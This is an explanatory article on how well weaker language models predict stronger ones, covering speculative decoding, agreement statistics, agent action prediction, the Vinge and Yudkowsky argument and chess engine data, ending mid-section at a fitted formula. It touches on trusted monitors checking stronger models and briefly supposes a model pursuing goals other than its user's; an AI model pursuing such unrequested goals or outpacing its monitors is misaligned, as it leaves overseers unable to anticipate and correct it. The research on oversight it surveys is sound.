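# How well weaker language models predict stronger ones

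## What it means for one model to predict another

A language model is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that continues whatever text it receives. It can write essays, answer questions and, when connected to software tools, carry out tasks. Developers release models of many sizes and strengths. Engineers want to know how well a weak model can predict what a strong one will do because small models are fast and cheap, so a correct prediction saves time. Safety researchers want to know because they hope to use weaker, better-understood models to check the work of more capable ones. The evidence comes from several lines of research that developed separately and measure different things. Most of it also concerns models well behind the strongest systems of late 2026, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing which pair of models produced it.

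The predictor is a model that guesses what another model, the target, will output. It can do the target's task itself and offer its own output as the guess, which most of the engineering work relies on, or it can answer a question about the target. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as whether a model's response to a hypothetical prompt would be an even or odd number. This is called self-prediction when a model answers about itself and cross-prediction when it answers about another model. Unlike a predictor that offers its own output, one that answers questions about the target can, in principle, forecast an answer it considers wrong.

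### The capability gap

The capability gap is how much more able the target is than the predictor. Researchers measure it by size (the number of parameters, which are the values a model learns in training), by benchmark score, or by how much each model reasons before answering. These measures often agree but can differ.

Size and benchmark scores can rank two models differently. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, beats its 397-billion-parameter predecessor, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, on the major coding benchmarks. The Decoder's *Qwen3.6-27B beats much larger predecessor on most coding benchmarks* gives scores of 77.2 against 76.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix, and 59.3 against 52.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The ranking by size also depends on which parameters are counted, because the older model uses only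 17 billion of its parameters for each piece of text and so has fewer active parameters than the newer one.

Two models of the same size can behave differently if one reasons less than the other. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) uses fast models to guess the next step of slow ones. The fast model can be a smaller model, or the same model with a shorter prompt and fewer reasoning steps. *Speculate While You Reason* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried both approaches on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. Its next step was predicted by smaller Qwen models and by Qwen3-4B itself, with a short stock phrase in place of its reasoning. On airline customer-service tasks, only 37% of Qwen3-4B's guesses without reasoning matched what it did after reasoning. Some of the mismatch probably reflects ordinary variation between runs rather than the missing reasoning, but either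 way, two copies of one model can often act differently.

### Four things to predict

The smallest unit of prediction is the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The usual measure comes from speculative decoding (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022, *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*), a method for speeding up a large model. A small model proposes several tokens, the large model checks them all at once, and the system keeps them up to the first rejection. Let q be the probability that the small model gave to a proposed token, and p the probability that the large model gives it. The system accepts the token if p is at least as large as q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. The acceptance rate is the share of proposals that pass this test, and it is 1 for two identical models. At any one position, it equals the sum, over all possible tokens, of the smaller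 of the two probabilities. This sum is the overlap between the two distributions, or one minus their total variation distance.

Even very simple predictors achieve some of that overlap. Leviathan and colleagues also tested two kinds of lookup table, one that ignored context and one that used only the previous token. Their acceptance rates ranged from 0.03 to 0.23, while small language models scored between 0.53 and 0.89 on targets of 97 million to 137 billion parameters. On English-to-German translation, a table of token pairs reached 0.20 against T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model. A token predictor has to beat a figure like that before its score is evidence that it captures much about the target.

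A cruder measure, top-choice agreement, counts how often the predictor's token is the one the target rates most likely. It can differ from the acceptance rate, as Meng (2026) shows in *Speculative Acceptance Does Not Decay with Position*. Suppose the target puts 51% on one token and 49% on another, and the predictor puts 49% on the first and 51% on the second. Their top choices never match, yet the acceptance rate is 0.98. Meng found a smaller difference when a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model predicted a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family on mathematics problems. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks among likely tokens. Raising it from 0.3 to 0.9 cut top-choice agreement from 0.917 to 0.836, but lowered the acceptance rate only from 0.927 to 0.915.

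The natural measure for final answers is agreement, the share of cases in which predictor and target give the same output. The simplest baseline is to always guess the target's most common response. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, as in an example from Binder and colleagues, always guessing "even" is right 80% of the time. This baseline is weak on multiple-choice questions because the option letters are arbitrary. A better baseline there is the agreement two models reach simply because both are often right.

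A predictor can also try to guess the next action of an agent, a model that works through a task in steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a booking system. The usual rule is exact match, under which a predicted action counts only if its type and all its arguments are right. This is strict enough that a search for "population of Lyon" fails to match one for "Lyon population". Ji and colleagues use exact match because their system runs the predicted call ahead of time, and the result is useful only if the agent then makes exactly that call. When training a predictor, they used a softer score, which gives nothing for the wrong tool and partial credit for overlapping words in the arguments. Ye and colleagues relax the test by allowing k guesses at once. If each guess succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, so three guesses at 30% each give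 about 66%. The formula assumes the guesses are independent and equally good, but a model's third choice is normally worse than its first. The baseline for actions is whatever the target does most often in that situation. If an agent has only a search tool, naming the tool does no better than the baseline, and all the difficulty lies in predicting the query.

Last, one model can predict a property of another's whole run, such as whether it will succeed, without predicting the steps. A model that estimates whether another model will succeed on a given task is called an assessor. A trusted monitor has a related role. It is a weaker model, judged unlikely to be deceptive, that checks a stronger model's work for misbehaviour. Levy, Goldberg and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, state the prediction problem in a general form. The predictor is given one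 run of the target: the prompt, the reasoning trace (the text that a model writes while working towards its answer) and the answer. It must forecast a statistic of the target's further behaviour, such as how much less often the target would give that answer if a sentence of the prompt were missing.

Raw accuracy is misleading here. If a target succeeds on 90% of tasks, an assessor that always forecasts success is 90% accurate but doesn't distinguish successes from failures. Researchers therefore prefer to measure how well the forecasts rank the cases. Levy and colleagues use a rank correlation, which is 1 when the forecasts put the cases in exactly the right order and about 0 for random guesses. For yes-or-no outcomes, a common measure is the chance that the assessor rates a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which is 0.5 for guessing.

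### How much agreement accuracy alone produces

Two models' accuracies alone limit how often their answers can agree. Suppose the predictor is right on 60% of a set of four-option questions and the target is right on 90%. The two accuracies add up to 150%, so both models must be right on at least half of the questions, and they agree at least that often. They can agree on at most 70%, because the target is right and the predictor is wrong on at least 30%.

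If two models' errors are independent, both are right on 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of questions. Both are wrong on 0.4 × 0.1 = 4%, and if wrong answers are spread evenly over the three wrong options, the models pick the same one a third of the time, which adds 1.3%. Two unrelated models would therefore fall at about 55% agreement in the band.

To correct for this, subtract the expected agreement from the observed one and divide by the most that the observed figure could have exceeded it:

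chance-corrected agreement = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If the two models agree on 62% of the questions, the score is (0.62 − 0.553) / (1 − 0.553), or about 0.15, so they agree only slightly more often than they would if they were independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses this arithmetic in a measure called CAPA, which also takes account of the probabilities the models give to each option.

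| How the errors fall | Both right | Same wrong option | Agreement | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never on the same question | 50% | 0% | 50% | −0.12 |
| Independently | 54% | 1.3% | 55.3% | 0 |
| The predictor repeats every error of the target and adds its own | 60% | 10% | 70% | 0.33 |

Without the correction, agreement rises with accuracy even between models that have nothing else in common. Goel and colleagues point out that two independent models agree on at least 81% of questions if each is right 90% of the time, but are guaranteed to agree on only 25% if each is right half the time. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) met the same problem in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, a study of small networks trained to imitate large ones. Among three independently trained models that are right 55%, 75% and 95% of the time, the weakest can agree with the strongest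 on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one must agree with it on at least 70%. This higher agreement doesn't make the middle model a better imitation. To address the problem, they trained a second imitator on a different large network and checked whether it agreed with the original large network as often as the first imitator did.

The maximum chance-corrected score depends on the gap in accuracy between the two models. With accuracies of 60% and 90%, the score cannot exceed 0.33 however closely the predictor follows the target, whereas two equally accurate models can reach 1. A wider gap lowers the maximum, so a fall in the score as targets get stronger need not mean that their errors have become stranger. Independence is also an artificial baseline, because some questions are easy for every model, and that alone pushes the score above zero.

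### Targets that do not repeat themselves

Rerun agreement is how often the target repeats its own output when run again on the same input. If the target answers B on 70% of runs and C on the other 30%, two of its runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, so an exact copy of the target, run once as the predictor, would be right 58% of the time. A predictor that always names B would be right 70% of the time. The highest accuracy possible with a single guess is the share of the target's most common output, which lies between the rerun agreement (0.58 here) and its square root (0.76). This limit does not apply to the acceptance rate, which compares whole distributions.

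The problem remains even at temperature 0, where a model always takes its top choice. Thinking Machines explained why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. A server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the hardware adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives slightly different totals, which occasionally changes which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. In the company's test, 1,000 identical requests to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 80 different texts, all the same for the first 102 tokens, according to *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable*. The most common text appeared 78 times, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, so the best possible guess at the full text would have been right 7.8% of the time.

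Agents vary more because each step builds on the last. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that small differences in tool results can change what an agent does next, even when the model always takes its top choice. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, removed that source of variation by using simulated tools that always gave the same result for the same input. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, each did 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequences of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments passed to them scored 0.69. The final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Arguments were less consistent when requests were vague, scoring 0.52 compared with 0.72 for clearly specified requests.

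An exact-match score for next actions means little without knowing how often the target's own runs match each other. The first step gives the cleanest comparison because the runs have not yet drifted apart. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026) defines first-action consistency as the rate at which repeated runs begin with the same type of action. Much of the drift also starts early, as Yagubyan found that 60% of first divergences came within the first two steps.

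### How small errors compound

A predictor that gets most steps right can still almost never get a whole run right. If it matches each step with probability p, independently of the others, it matches n steps in a row with probability p^n. For 100 steps, that probability is about 2 in 10 billion when p = 0.8 and 37% when p = 0.99. A 50% chance of matching all 100 steps requires p of about 0.993.

Real errors are not independent, and this can make a full match more or less likely. Meng found that rejections in the DeepSeek pair concentrate on words such as "wait" and "however", where the target may be about to change course. These words had an acceptance rate of 0.79, compared with at least 0.93 for numbers and operators. Unevenness within a run makes a full match rarer. If 60 of the 100 steps are certain and the other 40 are coin tosses, the average is still 0.8, but a full match is less likely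 than if every step had a 0.8 chance of matching. Unevenness between tasks makes full matches much more common. If half of all tasks are predictable at every step and the rest are matched at 0.6 per step, the average is again 0.8, but the predictor gets half of the runs entirely right.

Prediction is also harder when nothing corrects the predictor along the way. In speculative decoding, and in the next-action experiments of Ji and colleagues, the predictor always sees what the target has done so far, so a miss affects only one step. A predictor that must forecast the whole run in advance isn't corrected, and after its first miss it may be continuing a run that the target never made. But many misses are harmless, so a forecast can be wrong in nearly every detail and still right about how the run ends. In Yagubyan's tests, variation in tool arguments had no significant relation to whether the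 agent succeeded, while variation in the choice and order of tools did.

People tend to start from one of three positions on how well weak models can predict strong ones. Some argue that a weaker agent cannot predict the particular moves of a much smarter one, because anyone who could predict them all could play just as well. Others expect most of a stronger model's output to be predictable, citing the observation by Leviathan and colleagues that hard language tasks contain many easy steps, which much smaller models approximate well. A third group thinks a predictor's similarity to the target matters more than its strength. The best-known support for this view is the finding by Binder and colleagues that models trained to predict themselves did better than other, sometimes more capable, models trained on the same behaviour.

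## The view that a smarter agent's moves cannot be predicted

The idea that a weaker mind cannot foresee a stronger one's moves owes much to science fiction. In 1962 Vernor Vinge wrote a story about a chimpanzee whose brain scientists had linked to a computer. He planned a sequel about the first human to be linked this way, but never wrote it. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge* (2001), he recalls that he once tried something similar and the editor John W. Campbell rejected it, telling him "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhumanly intelligent characters offstage, or show them only as children or in disguise. His essay *Technological Singularity* (1993) extends the problem from characters to history. He wrote that writers who tried to extrapolate technology increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", because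 greater-than-human intelligence would soon be driving events.

Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an article on a reference site about AI safety, states that fictional characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. It adds that an author can cheat by planting the means of solving a problem in earlier chapters, choosing only puzzles that the character can solve, or deciding that a clever plan works. The novelist Larry Niven noted that an author can also spend months on a puzzle that the character solves in seconds. Each trick gives the author more time, information or control than the character has. A weak model with similar advantages might also predict a stronger one better than its ability suggests.

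### The argument from chess

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher and writer on the risks of AI, turned this rule into an argument about prediction. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), he imagines playing chess against Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If he could predict such an opponent's moves exactly, he writes, "I would necessarily be at least that good at chess myself". The argument has four steps:

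1. Suppose a weaker player can name, in every position and within the time allowed for a move, the move that a stronger player would make.
2. The weaker player can then make that move.
3. A player who makes the same moves gets the same results.
4. The weaker player is therefore as strong as the stronger one, which contradicts the assumption that it is weaker.

Yudkowsky adds that predicting an opponent's exact moves takes more than equal skill, because the predictor must also reproduce the opponent's errors, which would make the task "a problem of psychology, rather than chess".

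Yudkowsky, who described himself as a very weak player, thought he could still predict something about Kasparov's moves. He could guess that Kasparov was more likely to open with the king's pawn than with the king's knight's pawn, and that Kasparov would not allow checkmate on the next move. He was less sure that Kasparov would never leave his queen open to capture, since a sacrifice might have a purpose Yudkowsky had missed. He could also predict that Kasparov would win. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) compares this to riding to the airport in a friend's car in an unfamiliar city. The passenger can be confident of reaching the airport without knowing which way the car will turn at each junction. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the general claim that as an agent gets smarter, observers become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about their outcome.

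A random player can be as hard to predict as a skilled one. Suppose Yudkowsky writes down a probability for each of Kasparov's possible moves in every position, and a computer then picks moves at random with those probabilities. His forecast for the computer is the same as his forecast for Kasparov at every turn, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. If Kasparov makes a move that Yudkowsky thought unlikely, Kasparov has probably seen something that Yudkowsky missed, but if the computer makes the same move, it has probably blundered. Arbital explains the difference in terms of expected value. A player who picks the move with the highest expected value must have rated it above every alternative, so an unexpected choice by that player is evidence that the move is better than the observer thought, whereas a random choice is not.

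For the same reason, a low agreement score could mean that the target is skilled or that it is erratic. To tell which, a researcher also has to check whether the target's unexpected outputs are better than the predicted ones.

### What the argument proves

Yampolskiy (2019) presents the claim as a formal impossibility result. In his version, nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system. Both adverbs are needed, because the contradiction in the chess argument arises only if the predictor is always right. A predictor that is right 95% of the time can still play worse than its target, so the argument does not rule it out.

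How much worse the weaker player does depends on how many points its misses lose. Suppose a game lasts n moves, the predictor predicts the target's move with probability a, and each miss loses an average of c points relative to what the target would have scored from the same position. If the weaker player always makes the move it predicts, it scores n(1 − a)c fewer points per game than the target would against the same opponent. In a 40-move game, a predictor with 69% agreement misses about 12 times. If each miss loses 0.04 points, it scores half a point less than the target, the difference between a win and a draw. A predictor with 97.5% agreement misses only once per game, but its score is also half a point lower if that miss loses half a point. Two predictors can therefore be equally far below the target in strength but agree with it at very different rates.

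When several moves are equally good, a predictor can miss the target's move and still name one that is just as strong. It could miss half of the target's moves this way and play just as well. The University at Buffalo's *CSE702 Week 3*, a set of course notes on chess statistics, gives two measures of agreement between a player and an engine. One counts a match only when the player chooses the engine's first-listed move, while the other also accepts moves that the engine values equally. Exact match for agent actions resembles the stricter measure, so it can make a target look less predictable because of differences between equally good actions.

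The argument also assumes that the predictor works in real time and uses only its own abilities. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits the claim to prediction "without machine aid", using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that defeated Kasparov. A reader replied that a person could predict all of Deep Blue's moves by working through its calculations on paper. That is true, but the person would just be running Deep Blue by hand, too slowly to use the answer in a game.

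Given extra time, a slow predictor can catch up with a target that is merely faster, but extra time may not help if the target has ideas the predictor would never reach. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-level mind running much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a different quality. He doubted that a dog's mind would reach any human insight even after a thousand years of thought. Both kinds of gap can occur between language models. A weaker model might reach the same answer as a stronger one by reasoning for longer, or it might lack the knowledge to reach it at all.

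Arbital also makes an exception for simple, closed domains where the observer may already know the best play. Two competent players of noughts and crosses can never surprise each other with a better move. Similarly, a small model that adds correctly can predict the sums of a much larger one that also adds correctly, even if the larger model is far more capable in other areas.

### How often weaker chess players find the stronger one's move

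Comparing chess engines measures partial accuracy directly. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) compared the moves of many engines on the same positions, taken from online games between players rated 1100 to 1900. It tested versions of Stockfish, a traditional engine, that differed in how many moves ahead they could search, and Leela, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, at several stages of training. The rate at which two engines choose the same move is also how often the weaker engine would be right if it offered its own move as a prediction of the stronger one's.

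| Predictor for Stockfish at depth 15 | Same move | Predictor for Leela rated 3200 | Same move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 11 | 69% | Leela 2700 | 62% |
| Depth 9 | 63% | Leela 2200 | 48% |
| Depth 5 | 47% | Leela 1600 | 36% |
| Depth 1 | 45% | Leela 1000 | 28% |

The Leela ratings are internal to that project and do not correspond to human ratings. Still, in both families, weak versions predict some of the moves of much stronger ones. Stockfish at depth 1 chooses the same move as at depth 15 in 45% of positions, while a random guess among 37 legal moves would be right less than 3% of the time. Stockfish's agreement declines unevenly, falling by 22 percentage points from depth 11 to depth 5 but by only 2 more from depth 5 to depth 1.

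Human players gave a similar result. Those rated around 1900 chose the depth-15 Stockfish move about 41% of the time, and those rated around 1100 chose it about 36% of the time, which is a small difference given the large gap in skill.

These figures might be higher or lower in other positions. McIlroy-Young and colleagues left out each player's first five moves, many of which are memorised and would have been easy to predict. But amateur games may contain more positions with an obvious best move than master games do.

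Strength also doesn't fully explain the agreement rates. Maia, a network that the researchers trained to imitate players rated around 1900, matched Leela 3200 in 63% of positions. Stockfish at depth 15 plays far better chess than those players but matched Leela in only 47%, while the players themselves matched Leela in 46%. Maia probably matched Leela more often than the people it imitated did because it picks the most likely human move, which filters out many individual mistakes.

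The best of the Stockfish predictors matches 69% of moves, so if its misses are independent, it would match 40 moves in a row about once in 3 million games. The result of a game can be much easier to predict. *Chess Research and Public Interests* (Regan, 2026) gives a rating of 3544 for Stockfish 16 and about 2800 for players of world-championship calibre. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated d points higher has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. If the engine and human ratings are on the same scale, the 744-point gap gives Stockfish an expected score of about 0.99 per game. Someone who knows only the two ratings can therefore predict the result with confidence, without predicting any of the moves.

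Regan also studied which of an engine's moves people tend to find. He began after one side accused the other of using an engine in the 2006 world championship match. He started from the principle that a strong human player is more likely to find the best move when it is much better than every alternative, so playing the engine's move in such a position is weak evidence of cheating. *Scoping the Mind With Turing's Chess Machine*, another of his talks, gives more weight to agreement with the engine when many moves are nearly equal.

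McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that engines predicted human moves more accurately when the gap in value between the best move and the second best was larger, because the only good move is often an obvious one, such as recapturing a piece. This complicates the claim that a weaker player misses the moves that show the stronger player's skill, since many misses probably occur where the choice hardly matters. But the queen sacrifice that Yudkowsky feared is both much better than the alternatives and hard to see. Such moves could be a small share of all misses and still account for much of the difference in results.

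### What the view implies for language models

If the view holds for language models, a predictor's accuracy should fall as the capability gap grows. On questions with one right answer, raw agreement can hide this fall because it tends to rise with the target's accuracy, even if the two models' errors are unrelated. Among versions of one chess engine, agreement instead falls as the versions get further apart, because close versions share many choices, including bad ones. A fair test therefore has to account for both models' accuracies, how often the target repeats its own answers when rerun, and the fact that a wide accuracy gap lowers the highest possible chance-corrected score. The view would be doubtful if, after these adjustments, a predictor did as well on a far stronger target as on a slightly stronger one.

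The predictor's most serious errors should also occur mostly where the target uses its greater skill. On questions with known answers, this is partly true by definition, because the more accurate model must be right more often when the two disagree about the correct answer. Long tasks allow a better test, in which a researcher replaces the target's next action with the one the predictor expected, lets the target continue, and checks whether the result gets worse. If the replacements do no harm even when the target is much more capable than the predictor, the errors reflect differences in style or ordinary variation rather than skill.

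Finally, the outcome should be easier to predict than the actions that lead to it. This pattern alone is weak evidence of intelligence, as a reader of *Belief in Intelligence* pointed out. Anyone can predict that a thermostat set to 20°C will keep a room near that temperature, without knowing when the heating will switch on. Outcomes also tend to have fewer possible values, so a guess is more likely to be right. A chess game has three possible results, while a single position may offer dozens of moves. Each kind of prediction therefore needs its own baseline. The view would fail this test if weaker models beat the baseline when predicting a stronger model's next actions but not when predicting whether it will succeed.

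Predicting the outcome also requires knowing what the target is trying to do and whether it can do it. The passenger can predict that they will reach the airport only because the friend wants to get there and knows the way. Kasparov had a clear goal and a long record of wins, but a language model may be attempting a task at the edge of its ability, or pursuing something other than what its user asked for.

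## The view that most of a stronger model's text is predictable

Chess may make prediction look harder than it is for language. Every chess move is a decision, but much of a written answer is words that almost any competent writer would choose. A model solving a hard equation still has to copy symbols from one line to the next, close its brackets and finish its sentences. People who expect a stronger model to be mostly predictable argue that a weaker one can predict all of this, and that difficult choices make up only a small part of the text.

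People who hold this view mainly cite speculative decoding, which saves time only if a small model often correctly guesses what a large one will write. Many developers now build it into their products. *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2026) lists recent models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Tencent, Xiaomi and NVIDIA that support it.

### How speculative decoding works

A language model normally runs once for each token it writes, and much of that time goes on moving its parameters out of memory. Given a finished piece of text, however, it can compute its probabilities at every position in a single run. Checking several proposed tokens therefore takes about as long as writing one. Mohri, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Inference via Hierarchical Speculative Decoding*, describe the standard method, which works in rounds:

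1. The predictor writes k tokens, one after another. At each step, the system records the probability q that the predictor gave to every possible token.
2. The target runs once on the text so far plus the k proposals, which gives its own probabilities p at each position.
3. The system goes through the proposals in order, accepting each with probability p/q (capped at 1), and stops at the first rejection.
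4. It discards the rejected token and everything after it. It then draws a replacement from the tokens that the predictor underrated, in proportion to p − q.
5. If it accepts all k proposals, it adds one more token using the target's probabilities, which step 2 has already supplied.

Each round adds at least one token and at most k + 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The committee published", and only three tokens can come next.

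| Token | Predictor (q) | Target (p) | Smaller of the two | Underrated by (p − q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| a | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| its | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

If the predictor proposes "the", the system accepts it with probability 0.5/0.6, or five times in six. It accepts "a" two times in three and "its" every time. The acceptance rate is the total of the fourth column, 0.8. To see why, take any token x. The predictor proposes it with probability q(x), and the system then accepts it with probability min(1, p(x)/q(x)). The chance that both happen is

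q(x) × min(1, p(x)/q(x)) = min(q(x), p(x))

Adding this up over all tokens gives the acceptance rate a. The smaller of two numbers is half of their sum minus half of the difference between them, and each set of probabilities sums to 1, so

a = Σ min(p(x), q(x)) = 1 − ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|

The term ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)| is the total variation distance. In the example it is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.2, which again gives an acceptance rate of 0.8. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two models give to any event. With a distance of 0.2, the two models' probabilities for any statement about the next token, such as "it starts with a vowel", differ by at most 20 percentage points.

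The replacement step keeps each token's probability the same as if the target had generated the text alone. In the example, the system rejects 20% of proposals and always substitutes "its", the only token to which the predictor gave too low a probability. "Its" therefore appears with probability 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which matches the target. In general, if the target gives a token probability p and the predictor gives it q, the token enters the text through acceptance with probability min(p, q) and through replacement with the remainder of p. A poor predictor therefore slows the system but does not change the probabilities of its output.

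The acceptance rate also determines how much text each round produces. If every proposal has the same chance a of acceptance, independently of the others, the first i proposals all survive with probability a^i. Counting the one token that the target always contributes, the expected number of tokens per round is

1 + a + a² + … + a^k = (1 − a^(k+1)) / (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 4, this is 3.36 tokens. An acceptance rate of 0.5 would give 1.94 tokens, and 0.9 would give 4.10. Longer proposals help less and less, because the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − a), which is 5 tokens when a = 0.8.

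Many systems use a simpler, greedy version, which *When Is a Draft Accepted?* (Sharma, 2026) describes alongside the sampling version. Each model picks its most likely token, and the system accepts a proposal only if the two tokens match. The acceptance rate is then the top-choice agreement. In the example above it would be 1, because both models rank "the" first.

### Acceptance rates for recent models

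Leviathan and colleagues measured acceptance rates of 0.53 to 0.89 in 2022, using models that are now several generations old. In *Acceptance-Aware Draft Model Training for Speculative Decoding*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer pairs from the Qwen3 and Gemma 4 families. They first trained each predictor on 60,000 replies written by its target. The predictor then proposed seven tokens per round, under the greedy rule. The table gives the average number of proposals accepted out of seven. The figure in brackets is the acceptance rate per token that would produce this average if every token had the same chance of being accepted.

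| Target | Predictor | Chat (MT-Bench) | Code (HumanEval) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B | 2.67 (0.76) | 3.27 (0.81) | 3.83 (0.85) |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.27 (0.81) | 3.86 (0.85) | 4.40 (0.88) |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-4B | 3.36 (0.82) | 3.41 (0.82) | 4.54 (0.89) |
| Gemma4-31B | Gemma4-E2B | 4.90 (0.91) | 5.80 (0.95) | 5.98 (0.96) |

In all four pairs, the predictor's top choice matches the target's at least 75% of the time. Mathematics is the most predictable and chat the least. A solution to a school math problem repeats the numbers in the question and follows a familiar layout, while a conversational reply can continue in many acceptable ways. Long-form prose is about as predictable as chat, at 2.57 accepted tokens for the smallest Qwen predictor.

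The order of code and mathematics is less stable. In *PARD-2*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a predictor for Llama-3.1-8B that proposed 16 tokens at a time. It averaged 9.19 tokens per round on HumanEval (code) and 6.98 on GSM8K (mathematics), and again did worst on chat, with 4.22. Two coding tasks can also differ more from each other than code does from chat. Zhou and colleagues measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probability over more tokens. Across the ten benchmarks they used with Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, entropy was lowest on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and highest on SWE-Bench, where the task is to fix real software.

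Acceptance figures from different papers are hard to compare because each team trains and tests its predictors differently. Zhou and colleagues examined this problem for four well-known designs. On GSM8K, the published speedups of the best and worst differed by 4.60 times the target's normal speed. The difference fell to 2.84 when the researchers reran the same predictors on one system, and to 1.53 when they also retrained them on the same data.

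A comparison by An and colleagues gives better evidence about the capability gap. They used one predictor, without retraining it, on three Qwen3 targets with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. It averaged 6.14, 6.03 and 5.75 tokens per round, so making the target four times larger reduced the accepted text by only 6%. The drop was largest on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where the average fell from 7.23 to 6.47. On HumanEval it fell from 7.38 to 7.12. The overall drop is consistent with the chess argument, but it is small. The three targets are also closely related, and the researchers had switched off their reasoning mode, so the result may not hold for a target that works through a problem at length before answering.

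### What training adds

All of these predictors were trained specifically for this task, so their scores show how much of a target's text a small model can learn to predict. A weaker model that has never seen the target's output may do much worse, so an overseer can't rely on these scores to judge what an ordinary small model can predict.

Some predictors also use the target's internal computation. Each layer of a model produces a set of numbers, called hidden states, that the next layer uses. These contain part of the target's work on the next token. When An and colleagues let their predictor read the hidden states of Qwen3-8B, its average rose from 6.14 to 6.98 tokens per round. Mohri and colleagues used the target's early layers as the predictor. Their largest target was LayerSkip-70B, an 80-layer model trained so that its earlier layers can also produce text. On news summaries, the fastest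 single predictor stopped after layer 19 and made the system 1.58 times as fast as the target alone. This supports the idea that many tokens need only a fraction of a large model's computation, but an outside predictor has no access to that computation.

The acceptance rate also depends on the predictor's training goal, even when the sizes of the two models stay the same. Xia and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B to predict Qwen3-8B in two ways and compared the results at temperature 1. With the usual goal of matching the larger model's probabilities, the system accepted 2.82 of seven tokens on average. When the researchers trained the predictor directly to increase the expected number of accepted tokens, the average rose to 3.17.

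More training data and more layers bring diminishing returns. *Scaling Laws for Speculative Decoding* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied predictors that take the target's hidden states as input, with targets from the Llama, Vicuna and Qwen2.5 families. Increasing general training text from 1 billion to 100 billion tokens raised the result on chat from 5.13 to 5.43 tokens per round, with little gain after 50 billion. In their fitted formula, every tenfold increase in layers adds 0.74 tokens. Results on most benchmarks were still improving at ten layers, the most they tried.

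Pairs without such preparation score lower. Abdellatif (2026), in *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding*, used TinyLlama-1.1B to predict Llama-2-7B-Chat, both now old models. The average acceptance probability was 0.57 for chat, 0.54 for code, 0.53 for school mathematics and 0.52 for algebra. These averages include the predictor's second and third choices as well as its first, which lowers them, so they can't be compared directly with the figures for trained predictors.

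Chat was the easiest to predict, and the order was the reverse of the one Xia and colleagues found. Abdellatif suggests that chat models share stock phrases and openings that even a small model can predict, whereas a 1-billion-parameter model often gets the numbers in a calculation wrong. The experiment may exaggerate how predictable chat is, because each reply stopped after 64 tokens and openings made up much of the text. The errors in calculation are closer to what the chess argument describes, because the target gives a high probability to the right number and the predictor cannot work it out.

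### How the rate depends on each model's strength

*Speculative Decoding Scaling Laws (SDSL)* (Bozorgkhoo and Molybog, 2026) is the widest survey of unprepared pairs. It covers 130 pairs, made by combining 13 targets with ten predictors. The targets had 13 to 110 billion parameters and came from the OPT, Qwen1.5, Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Seed-OSS families. The predictors were OPT and Qwen models with 125 million to 4 billion parameters. The test text was prose generated from short descriptions of everyday situations.

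Acceptance rates ranged from 0.52 to 0.79. The lowest came from OPT-125M predicting Qwen1.5-110B, a model almost 900 times its size, and was still far above the 0.03 to 0.23 that Leviathan and colleagues got from simple lookup tables. This is good evidence that a far smaller model can predict a large share of ordinary prose without any special training.

Bozorgkhoo and Molybog then looked for a formula that gives the acceptance rate from the perplexity of the two models. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so a lower value is better. Their best fit was

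acceptance rate = 0.642 − 0.0067 × (predictor's perplexity) + 0.0130 × (target's perplexity)

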